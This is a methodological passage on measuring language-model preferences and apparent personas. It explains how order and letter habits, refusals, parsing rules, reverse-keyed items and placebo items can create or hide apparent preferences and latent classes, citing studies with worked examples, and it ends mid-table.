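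Dropping pairs is worse if the aim is to look for several rankings, because checking for cycles requires all three comparisons in a trio. Fifty items form 19,600 trios, but keeping a random half of the pairs leaves only about 2,450 trios complete. Using fewer items and keeping all their pairs may be better. With everything else unchanged, thirty items need 69,600 calls and give 4,060 complete trios.

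A researcher who wants to know whether there are several rankings should show each pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues prove that the order effect can sometimes be estimated when each pair is shown in only one order. Suppose x always comes before y and z, and y always comes before z. The log-odds that the earlier option wins are θx − θy + b, θy − θz + b and θx − θz + b. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves b, the order effect. But this calculation assumes that b is the same for every pair and that there is only one ranking, which is what the researcher is trying to test. A mixture of rankings can also make the result differ from zero.

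### Parsing, refusals and records

The rule that turns a reply into a choice can introduce its own bias. If the reply is "A cautious person would choose B", a program that takes the first capital A or B will record A. Such sentences may be more common for cautious options than for risky ones, in which case the error will look like a preference.

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of reading questionnaire answers against 484 hand-labelled replies. A simple rule, which measures how much of each answer option's number and label appears in the reply, did substantially better than a language model trained for the task. The rule marks ties as "inconclusive" and replies that match no option as "not present". Asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, reduced the share of rejected replies from 2.0% to 1.2%, and none of the models refused. Researchers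 should still check a sample by hand from every combination of order, letters and wording, because a low overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in one combination.

Refusals are likely to be more common with moral dilemmas, and discarding them can undo the counterbalancing. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which picks the first option 80% of the time and has no preference about risk, is called 100 times in each order. It refuses half the time when the risky option comes first and never when it comes second. The remaining data contain 40 risky choices out of 50 with the risky option first and 20 out of 100 with it second. Pooled, that is 60 out of 150, or 40%, which looks like mild risk aversion.

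Calculating the rate within each order and then averaging gives the correct 50%. This works here because the refusals don't depend on which option the model would otherwise have chosen. If they do, reweighting can't recover the missing choices, so the analyst should treat refusal as a third answer and report its rate for each format.

Neither correction is possible from a table of wins. The algorithm from Chawla and colleagues discards unparseable replies and returns only how many times each item beat each other item. Those totals don't show which letters or wording accompanied a choice, or how many replies were missing. The team's separate checks on order and wording needed more detailed records.

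The safest unit of storage is one line per call, written as soon as the reply arrives. It should contain the full prompt and raw reply, the parsed answer and the version of the parser, together with:

- the two items, their positions, their letters and the wording
- the session, the question's place in it and any booklet or sequence number
- the model version, provider, access route, time and random seed
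- the temperature, reasoning effort and whether the model could declare a tie

Settings that seem minor, such as reasoning effort and provider, can matter later. On identical pairs, Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b declared a tie in 12.7% of verdicts at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort. They also had to repeat their DeepSeek-V3.1 calls on a different deployment because the original provider had begun offering the model only on dedicated deployments. They used a single provider for the repeated calls so that the effects of switching between servers wouldn't be mistaken for variation in the model's answers.

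The calls for different formats should run in random order. If every risky-first question runs on Monday and every risky-second question on Tuesday, an overnight model update will look like an order effect.

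## Separating preferences from habits of answering

If a researcher shows every pair of options in both orders and averages the results, the average can hide a habit of always picking the same slot. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, by Won, Jang and Kim, gives the example of a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. If the examiner swaps the answers on half the exam papers, the student picks each one exactly half the time and seems to have balanced views.

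A response bias is a tendency to favor one end of a scale, one letter or one slot, regardless of content. The student has an extreme form called position lock, in which it always chooses the same letter or slot, whatever content appears there.

### Why a locked model looks neutral

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean. Each was a choice between two values, such as consistency and mercy, and no rule settled the answer. Every model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. To summarise how firmly a model chose, the researchers calculated an extremity index:

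extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of draws in which the model chose a given one of the two values. The index is 1 if the model always makes the same choice on each dilemma, and 0 if it chooses each value equally often on every dilemma.

On one dilemma about fairness, Claude Fable 5 chose the same value in 93% of draws, so the letter it answered usually changed when the options swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so it chose each value 20 times. Its P was 0.5, the figure expected from a model with no preference.

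Two opposite rankings can also produce a P of 0.5, which matters when looking for subagents. The table compares four ways of choosing between x and y.

| What the model does | Answers "A" when x is A | Answers "A" when x is B | Average for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers x | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ranks x first in half the draws and y first in the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
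| Always answers "A" | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An analyst who has only the averages could fit two components with opposite rankings to the choices of a model that ignored the options' content. Recording the answer letters separately for each option order would rule out that interpretation.

Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the same letter wins a majority in both orders. These are their results for the nine models, most of which they reached through the provider's own client software or programming interface:

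| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.986, partly because of how the two measures are defined. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so extremity can hardly exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked. For Opus that limit is 7/18, or 0.39, and its extremity was 0.34. DeepSeek slightly exceeds its limit of zero because it answered B in 95% of draws, not all.

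A more informative measure is how firmly a model chose on the dilemmas where it did not lock. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on its seven unlocked dilemmas and Sonnet 0.87 on its nine, so neither was neutral on them. These figures are probably too high as estimates for all 18 dilemmas, because they exclude the locked ones, and the model may really have been undecided on some of those.

### How many locked items to expect by chance

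A model with no preference and no habit will sometimes appear to lock. If it tosses a fair coin 20 times in each order, there is a 17.6% chance of a 10–10 tie within an order. A therefore wins the majority with a probability of (1 − 0.176) / 2 = 0.412, and so does B. The two orders are independent, so the probability that the same letter wins both is

0.412² + 0.412² = 0.339

An indifferent model would appear to lock on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek's count of 18 is far above that. An indifferent model would reach 11 or more, as Opus did, about 1.7% of the time, and 9 or more, as Sonnet did, about 12% of the time. Won and colleagues therefore treat the lock as established for Opus and undetermined for Sonnet.

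Collecting more draws does not lower the floor, because ties become rarer. With 100 draws per order, an indifferent model would look locked on 42% of items. The majority rule also doesn't measure how strong a habit is. A model with no preferences that answers A 60% of the time would look locked on 59% of items, or between 10 and 11 of 18. So Opus's total alone can't show whether the model is completely locked on a few dilemmas or leans mildly on all of them, but a mild lean can't explain its 40 answers of B on the fairness dilemma.

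Counting how often the model answers A is a better test for a letter habit. If a model has no such habit, a preference for x raises the number of As in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The expected number of As in 40 draws is therefore 20, whatever the model prefers. Without a letter habit, a count of 13 or fewer, or 27 or more, would occur at most 3.8% of the time, or on average in less than one dilemma in 18. Researchers should also report the share of As, because this test would usually miss a lean as mild as 60%.

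Separating a letter habit from a slot habit still takes the crossed design with four versions.

### The same model through different access routes

Won and colleagues repeated the test on the three models with the lowest extremity, accessing them in different ways. For Opus and Sonnet, they called the provider's API directly instead of using the subscription command-line client, and then also enabled reasoning.

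| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct calls | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8 | Locked | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 5 | Locked | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Locked | 18 | – | 4 |

DeepSeek has no middle result because it returned empty replies to direct calls that left no room for reasoning. For Opus and Sonnet, the whole rise in extremity happened when the researchers changed the client, before they turned reasoning on. The number of locked dilemmas later fell by two or three, but these drops are too small to attribute confidently to reasoning, especially since Opus reasoned on only 17.6% of prompts even at the maximum setting.

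A client can change a model's answers because it adds its own instructions to the question. Adding a typical agent's system prompt to direct calls moved Opus's choice rates by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by 13. It also reduced Opus's refusals from 85 of 720 to none. But the prompt did not reproduce the answers Opus gave through the original client, so it remains unknown which part of that client caused the lock.

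The effect depends on the client. GPT-5.5's choice rates differed by less than one point between direct calls and OpenAI's client, but by 25 points when the team used a third client. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what such clients send. By default, Claude's command-line client sent a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools with each question. Huang recommends making direct calls, recording the settings, and never using an agent client in its default configuration.

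A model's behaviour can change even when its route and name stay the same. Huang found that an order effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about half between June and August 2026, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a separate measure of yes–no bias stayed at −0.273. The comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Repeating some questions at intervals would help researchers detect such changes.

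### Refusals that become choices

A parsing error can also make a dilemma look locked. On a dilemma between pleasure and discipline, Haiku declined to choose in 26 of 39 replies, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". Won and colleagues' first parser accepted any A or B anywhere in the reply, so it recorded these refusals as choices and the dilemma looked locked. Under a stricter rule that accepts only replies beginning with A or B, that lock disappeared and a different dilemma became Haiku's only locked one. Both rules gave one locked dilemma out of 18, so the count alone would not have revealed the error.

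A separate parsing fault gave Gemini an extremity of 0.11, which rose to 0.80 when the team collected the answers again. The team could trace both problems because it had kept the raw replies.

Another way of handling invalid replies makes refusals look like indifference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each unparseable reply as half a vote for each option. If a model chooses x four times and refuses six times, this rule gives x 70% of the vote, whereas dropping the refusals gives it 100%. Neither number shows that the model refused most of the time.

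### A procedure for reporting locks

Won and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each item, record whether the same letter wins the majority in both orders.
3. Report the share of locked items beside every measure of how firmly the model chooses.
4. Do not interpret a low value until the lock share, with its uncertainty, has been compared with the chance floor and a tolerance set in advance.
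5. If many items lock, also report how firmly the model chose on the others, as a result about those items only.

The letter-count test can replace the majority rule in the second step. The fourth step matters most for small datasets, where failing to detect a lock is weak evidence that there is none.

The researchers don't claim that the answers with reasoning enabled are the models' true values. They wrote the 18 dilemmas themselves, didn't validate them as a psychological scale, and didn't collect answers from all nine models through matching routes. Four of the models come from one company. Language also matters, as choice rates moved by about 20 points on average in English. The experiment does establish that a score near 0.5 can come from a model that would choose by content under other conditions.

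### When a lock may express indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue instead that position lock, such as always picking A, is how models express indifference when the format gives them no other way to do so. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. On this view, the correct value for the $3,000 pair is 50%, and averaging the two orders recovers it. Utility models fitted to averaged answers also predicted held-out choices much better.

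The better predictions don't show that the letter expresses anything, because averaging would also improve predictions by removing a habit that determines the answer only when preferences are weak. But the car example shows that a lock on one pair can coexist with orderly choices between similar options.

It also suggests a test in which one option is changed in steps and the model's letter is recorded at each step. If the model follows the content at both ends of the range and sticks to one letter only in the middle, the options there are nearly tied. If it gives the same letter at $1,000 and $10,000, it is not responding to the amount. Indifference is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's results, because it would require near ties on all 18 dilemmas through one client and much firmer preferences through another.

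Huang's data also show habits having the most influence near a tie. The paper's model shifts a preference θ by a habit m, in the same way as the order term from Cai and colleagues:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

The additional parameter s sets how sharply the choice responds to θ. If m and s are both 0.2, the two versions give 73% and 27% at θ = 0, a gap of 46 points, but 99% and 95% at θ = 0.8, a gap of 4 points. A model can therefore look free of habits when every pair has a clear favorite, so the test should include some pairs that are close to a tie.

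### Reverse-keyed items

Changing the order of the options can't expose every habit. A model that tends to agree with statements, which psychologists call acquiescence, may do so whether "agree" comes first or last. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in surveys of people. When Braun tested language models on questions in English, they leaned toward "no". According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the direction of the bias depends on the model.

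The usual remedy is to vary the keying, the direction in which an item is scored. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing lowers it. A neurotic person would agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees out of habit would agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as an equation for respondent i and item j:

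xij = m + kj(θi − m) + bi + εij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θi the trait, bi the response bias and εij random noise. The keying kj is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones. On average, forward answers equal θ + b and reverse answers equal 2m − θ + b. If F and R are a respondent's average raw answers to the forward and reverse items, then

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

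Suppose a respondent answers neuroticism items on a 1–5 scale, with a mean of 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, close to the midpoint, and the bias is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = +1.0. A researcher who used only the forward items would report a score of 4.2 and describe the respondent as anxious, while one who used only the reverse items would flip their mean to 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and describe the same respondent as calm.

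The method also applies to choices between gambles. If the risky option is labelled A in some problems and B in others, an AI that prefers risk will switch letters to follow it, while an AI with a letter habit will keep giving the same letter. Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the extent to which items separate trait from bias in this way.

According to *Measuring single constructs by single items*, balanced keying would remove acquiescence completely only if forward and reverse items provoked it equally, which is unlikely when reverse items contain negations.

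### Bias and trait in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a fresh context.

The analysis rests on the correlation between forward and reverse means across respondents. Differences in trait push the two means in opposite directions and differences in bias push them in the same direction, so

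Cov(F, R) = σb² − σθ²

where σb² and σθ² are the variances of bias and trait. In people, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. In the models it was between +0.61 and +0.81. If the correlation is ρ, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. That gives 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

Five small or mid-sized models each gave the same numerical answer to every personality item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74, which implies a bias share of roughly 78–87%. Across the instruments with both forward- and reverse-keyed items, proprietary models had about half the average bias of open-weight models, but still more than the average human profile. Size made little difference among the open-weight models.

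These shares describe differences between models, so a bias share of 85% does not mean that 85% of any one model's answer is bias. The bias share would also be high if every model had the same strong trait and only the biases varied, but the trait estimates here mostly lay near the midpoint, which counts against that explanation.

### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers often treat correlated answers to different items as a sign of a real trait. In the models, these correlations depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, that proportion correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and close to zero on balanced instruments.

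The response equation explains the pattern. After the researcher flips the scores of the reverse items, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σθ² + σb², and two with opposite keying have σθ² − σb². If all items point the same way, bias adds to the apparent consistency just as a trait would. If half of n items are reversed, the average covariance is

σθ² − σb² / (n − 1)

This is slightly negative when the trait varies little. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability that is normally between 0 and 1, was as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. On instruments with nearly all forward-keyed items, it was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would usually take as evidence of a coherent trait.

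The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. Leaving out the personality items that contained negation changed the forward–reverse correlations by no more than 0.08, so negation doesn't explain the pattern either.

Some of the evidence is weaker for particular tasks. In one set of gambles, the order of the options coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a different attitude to losses could look like a habit of choosing options by their position. The response equation also leaves out other answering habits, such as preferring the middle of the scale.

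Meyer and colleagues caution against concluding that language models have no dispositions. They tested only two domains, used temperature zero and studied only models already trained as assistants. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", were written for humans and assume a body or a social life. The team also suggest reversing the response scale on half the items, which would take less work than writing reverse items, but nobody has yet tested whether this works.

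The experiment compares whole models, so it can't reveal personas within a single model. But it shows that the same answers can produce a convincing profile on one set of items and a different profile on another.

### How habits become classes

Suppose every respondent in a set of sessions has a risk tolerance of 3 on a five-point scale, but half have a bias of +1 and half have a bias of −1. On forward-only items, the first group averages 4 and the second averages 2, so a latent class model would find a bold class and a cautious class. The data would be identical if the two groups had no bias and their risk tolerances really were 4 and 2.

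| Source of the difference | Forward items, raw | Reverse items, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Traits of 4 and 2, no bias | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Equal traits of 3, biases of +1 and −1 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |

Reverse items let the analyst distinguish the two cases, but they do not remove the false classes. Averaging each respondent's recoded answers cancels the bias, but a latent class model uses the whole pattern of answers, so it will still find two classes in the second row, one high on every item and one low on every item. If the analyst recodes the reverse items first, those classes appear as mirrored profiles instead, and a careless reader could mistake them for two complicated personalities.

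Two trait levels combined with two bias levels make four classes. A four-class fit would be correct, but reporting four personas would imply four trait profiles when there are only two.

An answering habit that is the same in every session shifts all the answers together when every item is worded in the same direction, so the result is one class with a misleading label. The habit can create several classes if it varies between sessions, for example because some sessions open with many short agreements. A constant habit can also make sessions differ if the format varies, as when sessions use different fixed item orders or booklets.

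Psychologists have found classes of this kind in people. In *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items*, a mixture model identified seven groups, two of which answered the reverse-coded items in the same way as the other items. One appeared highly confident and the other unconfident, and together they made up 9% of the sample. *A Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis Model for Consistent and Inconsistent Respondents* (Steinmann, Strietholt and Braeken, 2021) included inconsistent answering in the model itself and placed 7–20% of respondents in the inconsistent classes. *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* uses a similar model to screen data for wording effects. Researchers studying AI could likewise include a class for habitual agreement in their models before looking for personas.

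### Several habits in one answer

Habits can also offset each other. Huang asked ten models, in 23 configurations, about twenty moral dilemmas, with separate questions on whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it. A consistent model that says "yes" to one question should say "no" to the other. Huang measures bias as the rate at which a model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsement, minus the rate when "no" does. A value of −1 means the model always answers "no".

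Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first and about −0.48 when "no" was listed first. Half the sum of these scores, −0.70, measures its bias toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias toward the option listed last. Averaging over both orders would have removed the bias toward the last option but not the larger bias toward "no".

GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same measure with "yes" listed first. In a yes/no format, though, affirming the question and saying "yes" are the same response, so a pull toward affirming could cancel out a pull away from the word "yes". When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, and varied the letters, the order and the question independently, the model showed a pull of +0.42 toward affirming the question. The size of this effect depends on the wording. It fell to +0.13, with an interval that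 included zero, when Huang rewrote the questions more thoroughly.

Free-text answers avoid these codes. Huang asked models to state their decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of them. Huang also compared each configuration's choices with ratings of how acceptable each action was, and the median correlation was 0.87. Free text is therefore a useful check on a sample of items, if the classifier is allowed to record "no clear decision".

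### What to report before fitting classes

Before fitting any classes, a researcher can calculate the following from the individual records:

| Report | For each | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers, refusals and parsing failures | Item and format | Missing answers can imitate a preference or a tie |
| Choice rates in each order, before averaging | Item | An average of 50% has several explanations |
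| Share of each letter and slot, and number of locked items against the chance floor | Model and access route | Locked items say little about content |
| Trait and bias estimates from forward and reverse items | Unit | Habits may differ between units |
| Variance of trait and variance of bias | Dataset | Classes may reflect either one |
| Choices on a stepped series of options | Selected pairs | A lock may mark a near tie |

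When the units are sessions, the formula (1 + ρ) / 2 can give a misleading bias share. If every question was asked in a fresh context, the correlation ρ between forward and reverse means is zero, so the formula gives 50% even though neither trait nor bias varies between sessions. Random noise in short questionnaires also pulls the share toward 50%.

It is safer to estimate the two variances separately from the raw answers, before recoding. Let S be the average covariance between different items with the same keying, and D the average covariance between items with opposite keying. Then

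bias variance = (S + D) / 2

trait variance = (S − D) / 2

In fresh contexts both should be close to zero, apart from sampling error. If S is 0.50 and D is 0.30, the bias variance is 0.40 and the trait variance is 0.10. Classes fitted to these answers would mainly sort the sessions by how the AI used the scale. The analyst should then either include the bias in the model or collect data in a format that reduces it, and should formally test whether the classes keep their meaning across formats.

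## Adding placebo and nonsense items

Crossed letters and reverse-keyed items expose habits that the researcher already suspects, but a negative control can also catch unsuspected ones. The researcher runs the whole analysis on data in which the effect of interest can't exist. For AI choices, this means adding placebo items, on which no real preference could produce the pattern under study. An example is a choice between two identical options. If the analysis finds a bold persona and a cautious one in the answers to such items, it would probably find them in any set of answers.

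*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same approach for research on the inner workings of neural networks. The researcher applies a method to many randomised versions of a network, such as copies with random weights, and compares the results with those from the real network. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish.

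### Questionnaires about nothing

In 2017 Andrew Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the made-up word "gavagai". One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Maul gave the items to 400 people and ran the usual checks. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) reports that Cronbach's alpha was 0.91 and that two correlated factors explained 99% of the variance the items shared. A factor is an unobserved quantity that varies continuously, whereas a latent class is a category. The gavagai scores also correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original questionnaire.

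Maul then removed the remaining meaning from the items. One version used Lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler text, and another had only item numbers. Alpha was 0.96 for both, and a single factor explained 92% and 98% of the shared variance. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from survey data by default and not treat them as evidence that a questionnaire measures anything.

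Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, replied that the questionnaires may have measured something. Each person could have silently replaced "gavagai" with a trait they chose and answered consistently about that trait. The items were also interchangeable, and people give similar answers to similar questions, so one should expect high reliability however people understood the items. They would have found it more damning if items picked at random from different questionnaires had fitted together just as well. They also accepted that people might have answered the first item at random and then stuck to that answer, which would support Maul.

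Arias and colleagues gave 610 people the gavagai items and asked what, if anything, they had thought the word meant. Of these people, 81.3% had given it a meaning.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

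In the full sample, alpha was 0.92. A one-factor model fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.61 (1 is the best possible), while a model with separate factors for forward- and reverse-keyed items scored 1.00. This split came from the people who had given the word no meaning. Among them, inconsistent answers to forward and reverse items accounted for 69% of the shared variance, compared with 5–6% among those who had read it as intelligence or personality. The reply by Rhemtulla and colleagues therefore explains the answers of most of the sample, but not of those who gave the word no meaning.

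In the second experiment, which is more relevant to latent classes, Arias and colleagues asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, including "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, with a fit index of 0.99, and the items had an alpha of 0.89. But three latent classes fitted much better, with a BIC of 7,701 against 8,749. The classes look like answering habits, since about 51% of people spread their answers over the scale, 41% mostly chose "very inaccurate" and 8% stayed near the midpoint.

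They were also very well separated. Analysts often measure separation with an entropy index:

entropy = 1 + (Σi Σk pik log pik) / (N log K)

Here pik is the posterior probability that unit i belongs to class k, N is the number of units and K is the number of classes. The index is 1 if every unit's membership is certain and 0 if every class is equally likely for every unit. The three nonsense classes scored 0.95. Three classes fitted to real adjectives about extraversion scored 0.79, and a single factor described those answers better than any number of classes from two to six. A high index is therefore weak evidence that the classes are types of person, or personas.

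Arias and colleagues also included seven meaningful items on unrelated subjects and found no common factor. This resembles the harder test that Rhemtulla and colleagues proposed, although the scale's author had selected the items for their low correlations.

If Maul is right, a class model produces tidy classes by default, and a researcher should give them no weight until a placebo run gives a different result. If Rhemtulla and colleagues are right, classes on nonsense items may reflect a real process, so the researcher has to find out how the AI interpreted the items. Their argument also applies to meaningful questions. If ten items all reword one gamble, anything that affects the AI's answers to that gamble could divide sessions neatly into two classes, so a test for personas needs varied items.

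### Placebos for a language model

Different placebos isolate different influences.

| Placebo | Example | Influence it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Identical options | A: Receive $50. B: Receive $50. | Slot and letter together |
| Options that differ only in letter | "Answer K or T", in both orders | Letter, separately from slot |
| Meaningless strings | A: cethonit. B: wirington. | Slot, letter and surface features such as length |
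| Irrelevant preamble | A recipe before a question about risk | The presence of extra text |

The researcher should process placebos the same way as real items. When the two options are identical, the researcher should label one copy "risky" and the other "safe" in the dataset, without telling the model, and assign their order in the usual way. For example, the earlier model picks the first option 80% of the time. If the design keeps the risky option in the same slot throughout a session, the analysis will find a risk-seeking class and a risk-averse class in choices between two identical $50 options, which shows that the design is at fault.

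Replacing the labels can show whether a bias depends on familiar letters. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among images labeled with two-character codes instead of A, B, C and D. It still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for a chooser with no position bias, so familiar letters can't fully explain the bias.

Meaningless strings need a check of their own, because a model may like one string better or associate it with a real word. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) uses a suitable test on legal exam questions, showing models the answer options without the question. If content plays no part, the chance of picking the correct answer in a given slot is just the rate at which the model picks that slot. These rates must add up to 1 across the slots. For two strings x and y, the condition is

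P(x when x is first) + P(x when x is second) = 1

If "cethonit" wins 80% of the time in first place and 20% in second, the two rates add up to 1. If it wins 80% of the time in first place and 40% in second, they add up to 1.2, so the string has some appeal of its own and the researcher should replace it. A sum of 1 doesn't prove that there are no preferences, since two opposite and equally common preferences would also produce it.

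Researchers can also swap the names between sessions. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with two invented currencies of equal value, the tenit and the tanas. The researchers wrote in the prompt that people nevertheless treat the two differently, and they switched which currency was favoured in half of the conditions. This would separate any appeal of the name itself from the effect of the stated preference.

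Irrelevant details can affect choices even when the model is told they are irrelevant. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two funds for investors who liked or disliked risk. The prompts stated that the investor had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. Changing the investor's attitude to risk moved the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points on average when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by 69.5 points when the stable fund had it. The gap between the two colour arrangements was large for three models and small or absent for the other two. Averaging over both arrangements didn't fully solve the problem, because on four models the effect of risk attitude remained below 90% of its size without colours. Keeping placebo features out of the real items is therefore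 safer than balancing them.

A good placebo for a preamble is a real preamble from a different question, because its length and style are similar. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this method with two AI judges that estimated the size of errors in energy forecasts. The judges saw no written explanation, the correct one, or one written for another forecast. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively, and their accuracy barely changed. The wrong explanation raised confidence almost as much as the right one, although its effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In a branching design, the researcher can replace some openings with unrelated text of the same length. If the sessions still form the same classes, the content of the original openings can't be the reason.

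### Adding an "indifferent" answer

A forced choice between identical options has no correct answer. Adding an "indifferent" option provides one, but models may also choose it for many real items. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral.

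Ren and colleagues tested whether such an answer makes choices more reliable. Their prompts described a user's attitude to risk and stated that the user was indifferent between, for example, vivid and muted colours. The attitude to risk should then not affect which phone case the model picks for the user. With forced choices, it often did affect the pick, even when the model could correctly report that the user was indifferent. The team then added the answers "indifferent" and "not enough information". The table shows how much probability moved between answers on 20 questions about colour when the attitude to risk changed. The last column shows how much of the attitude's normal effect on questions about risk remained.

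| Model | Shift, forced choice | Shift, "indifferent" allowed | Effect on risk questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 points | Under 1 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 26 | 98% |
| Mistral-24B | 83 | 56 | 102% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94 | 94 | 97% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 60 | Under 1 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53 | 29 | 79% |

The extra answers worked well for Qwen2.5 but made no difference for Gemma-2. In OLMo-2, the attitude to risk no longer affected colour choices, but it also lost most of its effect on the questions where it should have mattered. To justify the new format, the researcher therefore has to check that it preserves the preferences the model should express as well as reducing unwanted variation.

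Placebos help interpret the "indifferent" answer because it is known to be correct when the options are identical. If a model rarely gives that answer on placebos, it can't be relied on to give it for real ties. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on selection problems with a "none of the above" option. The four models never chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%.

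In a class model, "indifferent" should be a separate answer category. If two classes differ only in how often they use it, they may share the same preferences and differ in their willingness to state them.

### The simulated placebo

Placebo items can exaggerate the effect of habits on real choices because their options are identical. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that position bias was concentrated on choices between options with similar utilities. A model's answers might therefore split into two classes on placebo items but barely show the same habit when the model clearly prefers one option.

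A simulated placebo accounts for this. The researcher generates artificial answers from a single set of preferences plus the measured habits, then analyses them in the same way as the real data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) provides a precedent. It tested 37 language models as substitutes for survey respondents, and a statistical baseline that used no language model beat all of them on some of the standard quality criteria.

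A single utility is also a serious alternative to a mixture. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted one utility ranking to each of seven models in four subject areas. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

For pairwise choices, a simple version of the null model is

log-odds of i over j = θi − θj + b × o + c × l

This adds a letter effect, c, to the utilities θ and order effect b in the model from Cai and colleagues. The variable o is +1 if option i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and l is +1 if option i has the letter A and −1 if it has B. The procedure has four steps:

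1. Fit this model to the real data.
2. Simulate an answer to every call, keeping the real pairs, orders, letters, sessions and missing replies.
3. Fit the mixture to the simulated answers, choose the number of classes by the same rule as before, and record that number and the entropy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.

The p-value for the number of classes is then

p = (1 + simulated sets with at least as many classes as the real data) / (1 + all simulated sets)

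Here is an invented example. BIC selects two classes in the real data, and 1,000 simulated sets give these results:

| Classes selected | Simulated sets | p-value if the real data have this many |
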